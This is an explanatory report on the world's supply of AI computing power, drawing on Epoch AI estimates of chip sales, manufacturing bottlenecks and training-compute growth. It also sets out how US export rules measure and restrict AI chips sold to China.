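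Much of the disagreement over the export controls is about their purpose. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that they are aimed at advanced AI, not the chip industry. By that standard, Huawei's growth does not mean the controls have failed, as long as Chinese developers remain short of computing power. But it is a serious setback for anyone who mainly wants China to keep depending on American chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* warned in 2025 that the changes it describes could eventually put China at the centre of AI development.

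It is hard to know how much of the growth the controls caused, since China was subsidising its chip industry before they began. In an optimistic scenario from Epoch AI, China's HBM production grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be at least 13 times its 2026 output, but less than a fifth of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028.

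## The world's total supply of AI computing power

By the middle of 2026, companies had bought AI chips with the combined computing power of roughly 35 to 45 million Nvidia H100s. No chipmaker or government publishes this total, so researchers estimate it from company accounts, chip prices and customs records. Almost all public estimates come from Epoch AI, so any error in its method would affect most of the figures below.

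### From revenue to chips

For Nvidia, Epoch AI divides revenue by price. Nvidia earned $102.3 billion from AI computing in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. A few per cent of that came from software and cloud services, about $11 billion from the first Blackwell chips, and about 13% from the H20, the slower chip for China. That leaves about $75 billion for the H100 and H200. At an average price of $28,200, Nvidia sold about

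$75 billion / $28,200 ≈ 2.7 million chips.

The price is the least certain number in this estimate. Epoch AI puts it between $25,000 and $32,000 for 2024, which would mean 2.3 to 3 million chips.

According to a slide by Jensen Huang from late 2025, Nvidia had by then shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwells outside China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is about 8% too high for the older chips and 15% too low for the newer ones.

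The other designers disclose less. Epoch AI estimates the number of Google's TPUs by dividing what Google pays Broadcom for them, itself an estimate, by a price per chip based on production cost and Broadcom's margin. For Amazon it relies on one disclosure of Trainium2 volumes and the size of known data centres, and for Huawei on outside analysts. Epoch AI has the most confidence in its Nvidia figures and the least in Amazon's. In most of its 90% ranges, the top is about twice the bottom. The world total is probably less uncertain, because Nvidia makes up most of it and errors for different designers partly cancel.

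### The total and its growth

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total AI computing power at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, but the data covered only part of the last quarter of 2025. A later estimate implies a total of about 21 million at the end of that year. Epoch AI counted 3.4 million GPUs in Nvidia's Blackwell racks, or about 8.5 million H100-equivalents at about 2.5 each, and said they made up roughly 40% of the world's supply.

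The computing power that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Juniewicz and You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, as Nvidia's H100 reached the market just after ChatGPT set off a rush for chips. Earlier in 2026, Epoch AI estimated growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. The two results are consistent, because one year of sixfold growth and two of 2.5-fold growth average about 3.3-fold a year, but the lower figure better describes current growth.

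Epoch AI's sales table shows about 3.9 million H100-equivalents sold in the third quarter of 2025. Assuming sales grow 2.5-fold a year after that, the world's total reached about 35 million by the end of June 2026 and will reach about 57 million by the end of the year. Epoch AI data cited in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) imply a higher total of about 44 million, since more than 60 very large data centres had a combined capacity of about 12 million H100s in July, or about 27% of the world's deployed computing power. The 12 million seems to include sites still under construction, which may explain the difference.

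Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant. It may also reflect a lull between chip generations, because the data ended in July 2026 and included no sales of Rubin.

At 2.5-fold growth a year, about 60% of the computing power ever sold is less than a year old, and chips more than three years old account for only about 6%. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its total, but this makes little difference at that growth rate. It also counts chips when they are delivered, so the total includes some that cannot run until a building or power connection is ready. The chips in the January total would draw over 10 GW at full load, and a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as the chips inside it.

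Epoch AI has also estimated how fast all the Blackwell racks sold by the end of 2025 could run Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters, using benchmark results to correct for wasted time. The racks could generate about 20 billion tokens per second with prompts of 8,000 tokens, but only about 500 million with prompts of 128,000 tokens, which are common in agents' work. Epoch AI estimates demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second, growing roughly tenfold a year, so a shortage would affect tasks with long prompts first.

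### Suppliers, owners and countries

The table adds up Epoch AI's estimates for the third quarter of 2025, the last complete quarter in its January data.

| Designer | Chips sold | H100-equivalents | Share of chips | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1,032,000 | 2.37 million | 38% | 61% |
| Google | 781,000 | 0.80 million | 29% | 20% |
| Amazon | 575,000 | 0.39 million | 21% | 10% |
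| Huawei | 200,000 | 0.13 million | 7% | 3% |
| AMD | 114,000 | 0.20 million | 4% | 5% |

Google's and Amazon's custom chips made up half of the chips sold but only 30% of the computing power. Nvidia's share of computing power was 61%, the same as a year earlier. Over that year, Google's share rose from 13% to 20% while AMD's fell from 12% to 5%, so custom chips took share mainly from AMD, the second-largest seller of chips on the open market.

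Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They rent out much of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 14% of the world total.

The two developers' computing power has been growing faster than the world's supply, and Epoch AI points out that this can't last indefinitely. If their computing power grew fourfold a year and the supply grew 2.5-fold, their share would rise from 14% to 57% in three years. Soon afterwards, they could grow only as fast as the supply. Speeding up the supply's growth would be hard because AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending at the five large owners was on track to exceed their operating cash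 flow in the third quarter.

Epoch AI uses customs records to find out which countries the chips go to. This works because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so most of them have to cross a border. Epoch AI found that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. China has a larger share of the world's chips by number, about 18%, so its average chip is about half as fast as the average elsewhere. The Taiwanese outlet 蕃新聞 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* that the American share of computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

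Customs records give the declared destination of a shipment, so smuggled chips may appear in the wrong country's total. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about a third of China's computing power but 3% of the world's. Even at the highest estimate, the United States would have far more computing power than China.

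### Faster chips and more chips

The world's supply of AI computing power can grow because chips get faster or because factories make more of them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2019. Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, a newsletter summary of the study, puts the growth in the number of chips at 1.6-fold a year. Speed per chip must then have grown at about the same rate, since 1.6 × 1.6 ≈ 2.5.

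This 1.6-fold annual growth is much faster than the 36% a year Rahman found across all AI chips. Over six years, the first rate compounds to a factor of 17 and the second to a factor of 6. Much of the difference comes from which chips each study counts and how it measures their speed. Rahman's trend covers accelerators of all kinds by release date and leaves out the extra speed from matrix units, whereas companies that build the largest machines buy the fastest chips available and use their matrix units.

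A typical large machine of 2019 used Nvidia's V100, and one of 2025 might use Blackwell. Blackwell is 20 times as fast as the V100 at 16-bit arithmetic, a rise of about 65% a year over six years. Each Blackwell package contains two dies, and counting them separately reduces the rise to tenfold, or 47% a year. Most of the gap between the two studies therefore comes from differing definitions, and the 36% figure is the safer estimate of the gain from better engineering alone.

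The split between faster chips and more chips is even more lopsided in a single year of sales data. Between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, the computing power sold per quarter rose 2.9-fold, but the number of chips rose only 1.2-fold. Nvidia sold 3% fewer GPUs, because Blackwell was replacing the H100 and H200. Counted in dies, its sales rose 1.8-fold, and each die was about 1.6 times as fast. One year in the middle of a product change is weak evidence about the long-run trend, but it shows how much the split depends on when one chip generation replaces another.

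The computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has recently grown faster than the long-run trend. Epoch AI finds that it has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a rate of about 3.3-fold a year. Companies have been concentrating more of their chips at a few sites.

### Where the growth in training compute comes from

The computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four- to sixfold, according to Epoch AI. Bigger machines account for only part of this growth.

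| Source of growth | Factor per year | Share of the growth, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.6× | 29% |
| More chips | 1.6× | 29% |
| Longer runs and everything else | 2.0× | 42% |
| Training compute | 5× | 100% |

The last factor is calculated by dividing the total by the other two, so errors in any of those figures affect it. If the total grew fourfold or sixfold a year instead of fivefold, the last factor would be 1.6 or 2.3. Pilz and colleagues use 4.1-fold annual growth since 2010, which also gives about 1.6.

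Two well-known models give a rough idea of how much of the remainder comes from longer runs. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 in about two weeks, and Epoch AI calculates that xAI's Colossus could have done the same work in under two hours. The largest known training run is that of xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If it had used all of Colossus when the site had about 200,000 H100s, at 35% utilisation, it would have taken

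5 × 10²⁶ / (200,000 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.35) ≈ 7.2 million seconds,

or about 12 weeks. That is six times as long as GPT-3's run, an increase of about 1.4-fold a year. The utilisation is an assumption, and so is the idea that the whole machine worked on nothing else.

The other 1.4-fold or so must come from a mix of changes. Developers have raised utilisation, moved some of the arithmetic from 16 bits to 8, and given single models a larger share of their machines. These changes all have limits, because utilisation can't exceed 100%, number formats can't get much shorter, and a run can't use more than the whole machine unless its developer links several sites.

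Run length has a limit too. Suppose a developer wants to have done as much computation as possible by a given date and can't change machines midway. Starting earlier gives a longer run on an older, slower machine. If the best available machine becomes 2.5 times as fast every year, a run of *L* years does an amount of work proportional to

*L* / 2.5^*L*

This is largest when *L* = 1 / ln 2.5, or about 1.1 years. A longer run would do less computation than a shorter one that started later on newer hardware. Runs of 12 weeks could therefore grow less than fivefold before reaching this length, which would take four or five years at 1.4-fold growth a year. Better training methods shorten the best length further, because a run that starts later can also use newer methods. Once developers can gain no more by lengthening runs, training compute can grow only about as fast as the machines do, unless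 they build the machines faster.

### Shared factories

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design different chips, but all depend on the same three manufacturing steps. TSMC or a competitor makes the processor dies. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A packaging line then mounts the dies and memory stacks on a shared base. For nearly all high-end AI chips, this last step uses a TSMC process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate).

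Epoch AI estimates the supply at each step much as it does for chips. For example, it divides TSMC's revenue from each manufacturing process by the price of a wafer, then scales up the result, assuming that TSMC has about 90% of the world's most advanced capacity.

| World supply | Start of period | End of 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-nanometre wafers per quarter, from early 2024 | 80,000 | 445,000 | 5.6× |
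| 5-nanometre wafers per quarter, from early 2024 | 386,000 | 640,000 | 1.7× |
| CoWoS wafers per month, from the end of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | 65,000–75,000 | about 5× |
| HBM sales per quarter, from early 2024 | $2.5 billion | $11.2 billion | 4.5× |

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, packaging and HBM limited AI chip production in 2025, but processor dies did not. Nvidia sold about 890,000 Blackwell packages in the third quarter of 2025, with two dies each. At about 60 dies per wafer, Nvidia needed an estimated 30,000 wafers, or roughly 4% of the world's 5-nanometre supply. Even if half the dies had been faulty, it would have needed only 9%. Phone and computer makers use most of the rest, and AI companies can outbid them. Packaging lines and HBM have few other large customers to outbid, so making more AI chips requires new factories.

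Multiplying the number of chips each designer sold that quarter by the memory on each chip gives a rough breakdown of HBM use. Nvidia used about 64%, Amazon 14%, Google 9%, AMD 7% and Huawei 6%. Google's share was small relative to its computing power because most of its TPUs were Trilliums, which have a sixth of Ironwood's memory. By the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom was shipping mostly chips of about Ironwood's class, so TPUs as a whole probably needed over four times as much memory as a year before. As custom chips become more powerful, they compete more directly with Nvidia's chips for HBM.

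Buying chips from a second or third designer protects a buyer against one company's prices and design mistakes, but hardly at all against an earthquake in Taiwan or a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. Huawei is the main exception because it increasingly relies on Chinese factories.

*American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (May 2026), from the American think tank CNAS, called chip production a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing and noted that new factories take years to build. Packaging estimates suggest that the constraint will continue. Epoch AI's sources expect CoWoS packaging capacity to reach 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, about 1.4 times the level of a year earlier. For computing power to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, each wafer has to carry about 1.8 times as much computing power as the year before. Rubin, with 3.5 times Blackwell's 8-bit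 speed, could provide that increase for a year or two.

The cost of making the chips is a small part of what buyers spend. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers spent about $53 billion in total on components in 2025, while Nvidia's revenue from AI computing was $111 billion in nine months. Designers could therefore afford to pay much more for scarce packaging and memory, but in the short term higher prices mostly determine who gets the existing supply.

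### Hardware assumptions in AI forecasts

Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability often start with how much computation developers will be able to afford. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, estimated when developers could afford to train a transformative AI system (one with an effect comparable to the industrial revolution). It assumed that the computation a dollar buys would double about every 2.5 years. This assumption has held up well. It matches the trend in speed per dollar that Epoch AI measured, even before counting the gains from shorter number formats.

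Cotra's assumption about spending has been less accurate. She expected the most expensive training run to cost about $1 billion in 2025, and spending to double every two years after that. Epoch AI finds that the cost of the leading AI supercomputers has doubled every 13 months. Each supercomputer is used for many training runs, so its cost differs from that of a single run. But if spending on training runs grew that fast, a given amount of training compute would become affordable years earlier than her model predicted.

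The *Compute Forecast* in the April 2025 scenario AI 2027 predicted that the world's AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents to 100 million by the end of 2027. Its starting figure was about right, since Epoch AI's sales data add up to 9.6 million at the end of March 2025.

| H100-equivalents | AI 2027 forecast | Epoch AI's data and trend |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 18–23 million | about 21 million |
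| End of 2026 | 41–51 million | about 57 million |
| End of 2027 | 100 million | about 147 million |

The forecast's range depends on whether its figure of 10 million refers to the end of 2024 or to spring 2025. The last column's figures for years after 2025 are based on sales continuing to grow 2.5-fold a year, which limited supplies of packaging and memory may prevent. So far the forecast has been close and, if anything, too low.

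It divided the growth into a factor of 1.35 from more efficient chips and a factor of 1.65 from higher production. Efficiency here means speed per unit of silicon area, so adding a second die to the package counts as higher production. The 35% efficiency gain is nearly the same as Rahman's 36%, and measuring by area avoids confusion about what counts as one chip.

#### If single chips improve more slowly

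Pilz and colleagues also extended their trends to 2030. The leading supercomputer would then have 2 million chips, perform 2 × 10²² operations per second with 16-bit numbers, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW of power. That implies 10,000 trillion operations per second for each chip, 2.5 times Rubin's 16-bit speed.

If speed per chip had grown 36% a year from 2025 instead of 60%, the same machine would need (1.6 / 1.36)⁵ ≈ 2.3 times as many chips.

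| Speed per chip from 2025 to 2030 | Chips | Hardware cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 1.6-fold a year | 2 million | $200 billion | 9 GW |
| Grows 1.36-fold a year | 4.5 million | $450 billion | 20 GW |
| Doesn't grow | 21 million | $2.1 trillion | 94 GW |

These figures assume that a slower chip costs as much and uses as much power as a faster one. That probably overstates the effect, because some of the recent gains came from larger packages that cost more and draw more power. A company that can't get faster chips would also spend less on replacing old ones. Even so, the single machine in the middle row would need about as much power as the world's entire stock of AI chips and their data centres needed in January 2026. Developers would more likely accept a smaller machine. With 2 million chips and chip speed growing 36% a year, it would be 2.3 times slower than projected. The leading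 supercomputer would reach the projected speed about a year later if the number of chips kept growing 1.6-fold a year.

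## US export rules that judge a chip by its performance

Since October 2022, the US government has used performance measures to decide which AI chips companies can sell to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes these rules, has changed the measures several times, mostly because chips just below each limit proved more useful than it had intended.

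The rules require a licence to export any chip above a threshold, rather than banning such exports outright, and BIS decides how strictly to review applications. Under a "presumption of denial" it refuses nearly all of them, while "case-by-case review" gives applicants a real chance of approval. The strictest treatment applies to Macau and to countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

### The 2022 test of speed and links

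BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) argued that China was using advanced chips to design nuclear weapons and missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. A chip needed a licence if it met two conditions. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800. It also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 GB per second or more, not counting traffic to memory, as Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022) explains.

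Nvidia's A100 only just met both conditions. It scored 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links carried exactly 600 GB per second.

Because the rules restricted only chips that met both conditions, Nvidia could keep selling fast chips in China by slowing down their links, which matter most for training. The A800 and H800, its Chinese versions of the A100 and H100, had links of 400 GB per second. The H800 kept the H100's full speed at AI arithmetic, more than three times the limit. The slower links evidently made training harder but did not prevent it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months, using custom communication code.

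### The two scores of 2023

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced this test with two scores. The first is

total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × *M* × *b*

where *M* is the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can do each second, in trillions, and *b* is the bit length of the numbers it multiplies. The 2 is there because each step counts as two operations. In practice, TPP is the dense peak speed on the specification sheet times the number of bits. The calculation covers all the processing units on the chip, and if the score differs between number formats, the highest one counts. An H100 scores 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

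Halving the number of bits in a format usually doubles a chip's speed, and multiplying by the bit length cancels out that gain. A manufacturer therefore can't change the score much by quoting a different format.

The second score is

performance density = TPP / die area

where the area is in square millimetres and includes only processor dies with modern three-dimensional transistors, which manufacturers introduced at around the 16-nanometre generation. The H100's die is 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4.

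Export Compliance Daily lists the thresholds. A chip belongs to a tier if it meets either of that tier's two rows.

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper (3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The 4,800 limit is unchanged, but a chip above it now needs a licence however slow its links to other chips are, as National Law Review notes. BIS added a density measure to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones, according to Baker McKenzie. If a designer split an A100 into three equal chips, each would score 1,664, well under 4,800, but its density would still be about 6.0, so it would fall into the upper tier.

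In practice, the lower tier limits a data-centre chip with a single die to a score just below 2,400. To avoid the tier with a higher score, the chip's density must be under 1.6. That takes at least 1,500 square millimetres of silicon, far more than the 858 square millimetres that can be printed as a single die.

The table scores four very different chips, including Groq's first-generation chip with its on-die memory.

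| | H100 | H20 | Google TPU v7 (Ironwood) | Groq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense peak (trillion/s) × bits | 989 × 16 | 148 × 16 | 2,307 × 16 | 750 × 8 |
| TPP | 15,800 | 2,368 | 36,900 | 6,000 |
| Die area (mm²) | 814 | 814 | unpublished | 725 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 | not needed | 8.3 |
| Tier | upper | none | upper | upper |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, and it falls just short of both rows of the lower tier. Two smaller Nvidia chips for the same market also fell just below a limit. The L20 had a density of about 3.1, against a limit of 3.2, and the L2 had a TPP of 1,544, against a limit of 1,600.

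The TPU's density doesn't matter because its TPP alone is nearly eight times the upper limit. The same scores apply to Google's custom chip and to GPUs, which makes them easy to use as designs become more varied, but they measure only arithmetic.

### What the scores leave out

The H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic score, but it has more memory (96 GB instead of 80) and reads it faster (4 TB per second instead of 3.35). With the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, a single user would get at most about 57 tokens per second from an H20 and 48 from an H100.

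The H20's advantage over the H100 grows when it serves several conversations at once. With the model loaded at 8 bits, an H20 has 26 GB of memory free and an H100 has 10 GB. If each 4,000-token conversation needs 1.3 GB, the H20 has room for 20 and the H100 for 7. Including the time to read the conversations' data from memory, the H20 generates about 830 tokens per second in total and the H100 about 300.

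This exaggerates the difference, because operators usually split a model over several chips. A server with eight H100s could hold about 440 of these conversations and generate roughly 18,000 tokens per second, while arithmetic speed would limit eight H20s to about 17,000. By these estimates, which leave out communication between chips, the two servers are about equal at generating text, even though the H100 server's score is 6.7 times as high. The H100 would still be far faster at processing prompts and at training.

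TPP is also misleading for the Groq chip, but in a different way. The chip's TPP is 2.5 times the H20's, and it belongs to the upper tier, but TPP doesn't account for its tiny memory capacity or its very high bandwidth.

BIS set the original limits in 2022, when it was mainly concerned with training and simulation. Memory matters more now that developers use much more of their computing for inference and reinforcement learning.

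### Limits on memory

In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It covers memory stacks with more than 2 GB per second of bandwidth per square millimetre of area. A typical stack of HBM3, the kind in the H100, moves 819 GB per second and covers about 120 square millimetres, which works out to nearly 7 GB per second per square millimetre. The rule applied to stacks sold separately, not to those already mounted beside a processor, so Nvidia could still sell the H20.

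In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed an export licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. The government began granting some licences four months later.

A much larger change followed in January 2026. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200, and equivalent or less advanced chips, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. (DRAM is the type of memory used in HBM.)

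| | TPP | DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Eligible for case-by-case review |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | yes |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | yes |
| Google TPU v7 | 36,900 | 7,400 | no |
| Nvidia B200 | 40,000 | 8,000 | no |
| Groq, first generation | 6,000 | 0 | yes |

The memory limit prevents a repeat of the H20. If Nvidia halved a B200's arithmetic speed and kept all of its memory, the chip would score about 20,000, but its memory bandwidth would still disqualify it. However, the limit covers only DRAM, not memory built into the processor die, so the Groq chip counts as having no bandwidth.

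For these sales, BIS requires the exporter to show that the sales won't delay orders from US customers and that the chips' combined TPP is no more than half the total TPP it has shipped to customers in the United States, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The chips can't go to military users, and an independent laboratory in the United States has to test them first. The government also charges a 25% tariff, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

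### The rule on remote use

All of these rules covered where a chip went but not who used it over the internet. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power remotely was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad even if the rules kept it from buying them in China.

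BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has restricted remote access to advanced chips since 19 November 2026. Exporters need a licence to supply these chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or another embargoed country. BIS reviews applications case by case. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following an executive order.

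Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, in a single data centre or across several that work as one. An operator also needs a licence if it starts serving such customers on that scale after the chips have arrived. Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

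The limit of 12 million equals the combined performance score of about 760 H100s. At 35% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, those chips would take about 60 years to do the computation used to train xAI's Grok 4. But DeepSeek's V3 needed about 2.8 million chip-hours, which 760 H800s could provide in roughly five months. The limit seems low enough to stop a customer from coming close to the largest training runs, but not from training a model that was impressive two years earlier.

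The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be passed on. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. BIS had already extended controls beyond China's borders in 2023, and in May 2026 it confirmed that they cover foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

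Chip factories also face stricter checks, because they often can't tell how fast a customer's design will run. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) had them presume that an advanced processor belonged to the upper tier unless they could show otherwise, for example by showing that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The November rule gives designers in countries where the chips need a licence fewer ways to overcome the presumption.

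As of early December 2026, the two scores from 2023, the HBM limit and the January policy on H200-class chips all remain in place alongside the November rule. That rule is interim, so BIS can still revise it after the public comment period ends on 19 January 2027. Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote use to the export control law. Introl reports that the House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22. A law would be harder for a later administration to undo, and would give the government a firmer answer to anyone who cites the 2009 and 2014 opinions.

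### How fixed limits age

The 4,800 limit hasn't changed since 2022, while chips have become much faster.

| Year | Nvidia's leading data-centre chip | TPP | Multiple of 4,800 | Nvidia's leading consumer card | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | A100 | 4,992 | 1.04 | RTX 3090 | 2,270 |
| 2022 | H100 | 15,800 | 3.3 | RTX 4090 | 5,290 |
| 2024–25 | B200 | 40,000 | 8.3 | RTX 5090 | 6,700 |
| 2026 | Rubin | 140,000 | 29 | – | – |

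The limit once applied only to the best data-centre chip in the world, but it now covers some gaming graphics cards. The 2023 rule exempts chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres, but only if they score below 4,800. Nvidia therefore made slightly slower versions of the RTX 4090 and 5090 for China, which score about 4,700 and 4,750. The next card down in 2025, the RTX 5080, scores about 3,600. If its successors improve by 36% a year, the long-term trend for AI chips, they will pass the limit after about a year of progress.

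The gap between permitted and leading chips has widened even faster. The H100 scored 6.7 times as high as the H20, and Rubin scores 59 times as high. Part of this increase comes from Nvidia's focus on short number formats, since Rubin would score 64,000 if the rule counted only 16-bit arithmetic.

Limits on total computing power become outdated in the same way. A limit of 12 million points is equivalent to 760 H100s, which fill about 95 servers, but only 86 Rubins. One Rubin rack, with 72 chips, stays under the limit, but two racks exceed it.

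The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences almost worldwide, had the same problem. Export Compliance Daily reported that one exception would have let each buyer in many countries receive chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million a year. That equals about 1,700 H100s but fewer than three racks of Rubins. SIA (2025), the US chip industry's trade association, called the rule "poorly calibrated" and complained that the government had not formally consulted the industry. BIS never enforced the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally repealed it.

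### Fixed, rising or relative limits

A fixed limit makes sense if the danger depends on an absolute amount of computation. Some of the reasons BIS gave in 2022 fit this description. Simulating a nuclear explosion, for example, takes the same number of operations however fast other countries' chips are. Companies can also plan around a fixed limit. For AI, however, better methods keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given ability, so by this argument the limit should fall over time. A lower limit would cover even more consumer products, and BIS would have to spend more of its effort on chips of little military interest.

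The official argument for raising limits, as Jeffrey Kessler of BIS put it in the agency's press release on the H200, is that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology". A higher limit lets BIS concentrate on the most capable chips and lets American companies keep more of their foreign sales. But an H200 doesn't become less useful because Nvidia has released a better chip, and a buyer can make up for slower chips by linking more of them. The size of the increase also matters. If the 4,800 limit had risen by 36% a year from October 2022, it would have reached about 13,000 in January 2026, but BIS chose 21,000 for its new review policy.

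Another option is to tie the limit to the best American chip, which would keep the US lead per chip constant. The H20's score was 15% of the H100's, and the January policy's limit of 21,000 is 15% of Rubin's 140,000. By that standard, the January policy is now about as strict as the 2023 rule was when Nvidia designed the H20. It was much looser when BIS adopted it, because Blackwell was then Nvidia's newest chip on sale. The weakness of a relative limit is that each new Nvidia product would automatically allow exports of faster chips, whether or not those exports had become any safer.

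The limit could instead follow what China can make for itself. Huawei's 910C would score about 12,000, five times as much as the H20, so refusing to sell China a chip as fast as the H20 does little to limit the speed of the chips it has. But Huawei can't make nearly enough of them, so unlimited sales of American chips that only matched the 910C could multiply China's total computing power. A limit based on Chinese chips would therefore need a limit on quantity as well, and officials would have to rely on disputed estimates of Huawei's output.

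#### Whether to count memory bandwidth

The H20 is the best argument for including memory bandwidth in the export rules, because it was competitive with a restricted chip at generating text. But bandwidth can also mislead, since a Groq chip has plenty of it but can hold only a tiny part of a large model. A sensible test would probably have to consider both memory capacity and bandwidth, and include memory on the die.

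More criteria also make the rules harder to follow. When BIS asked for comments on the 2022 rule, one commenter said that only a few specialists could fully understand the text. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculation.

The way the criteria combine may matter more than their number. In 2022 a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both limits, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by changing just one feature, as it did with the H800. Under the January 2026 policy, a chip that exceeds either limit is ineligible for case-by-case review. This prevents that workaround but also excludes some chips that are strong in only one respect.

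### What the rules have achieved

The rules' clearest effect was on Nvidia, which responded to each one by designing slower products for China. The H20 was much slower at arithmetic than the H800 it replaced. China still has far less AI computing power than the United States, and Introl, a data-centre services company, says the controls have widened the gap. The controls probably contributed, but American companies were also spending far more on AI, and some of the gap would exist without any controls.

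Prices and shortages are more direct evidence that the rules restrict supply. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported in early November 2026 that rented capacity abroad and the Nvidia cards that China could still legally buy were both running short. The black-market price of a rack with Nvidia's B300 chips had reached $2.8 million. The remote-access rule had not yet taken effect, but companies may have been preparing for it, and Nvidia had already told its overseas cloud partners to keep 51% of their business non-Chinese.

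Only early figures are available on the new rule. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of the research firm's findings, reports that cloud companies had delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI business by 5 December. This shows that the rule has disrupted the market, but not yet how much computing power Chinese developers will lose, because the delayed contracts may only be on hold until licences are granted. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may move training to China and keep running finished models abroad.

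According to the same summary, more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. Depending on the mix of chips, that is roughly 1.1 to 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which is in the upper part of Epoch AI's estimated range for smuggling through 2025 and more than Huawei's expected output for 2026. The performance limits have made advanced chips scarcer and more expensive in China, but a large share of the computing power there still comes from chips the limits were meant to block.

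## Limits counted in operations or in chips

Export rules affect which chips a buyer can get, but mostly don't limit how the buyer uses them. Several newer laws impose duties on developers whose models took more than a set number of operations to train. A draft international agreement would go further and require monitoring wherever anyone links more than a few chips. Faster chips change the effect of both kinds of limit, even if the written thresholds stay the same.

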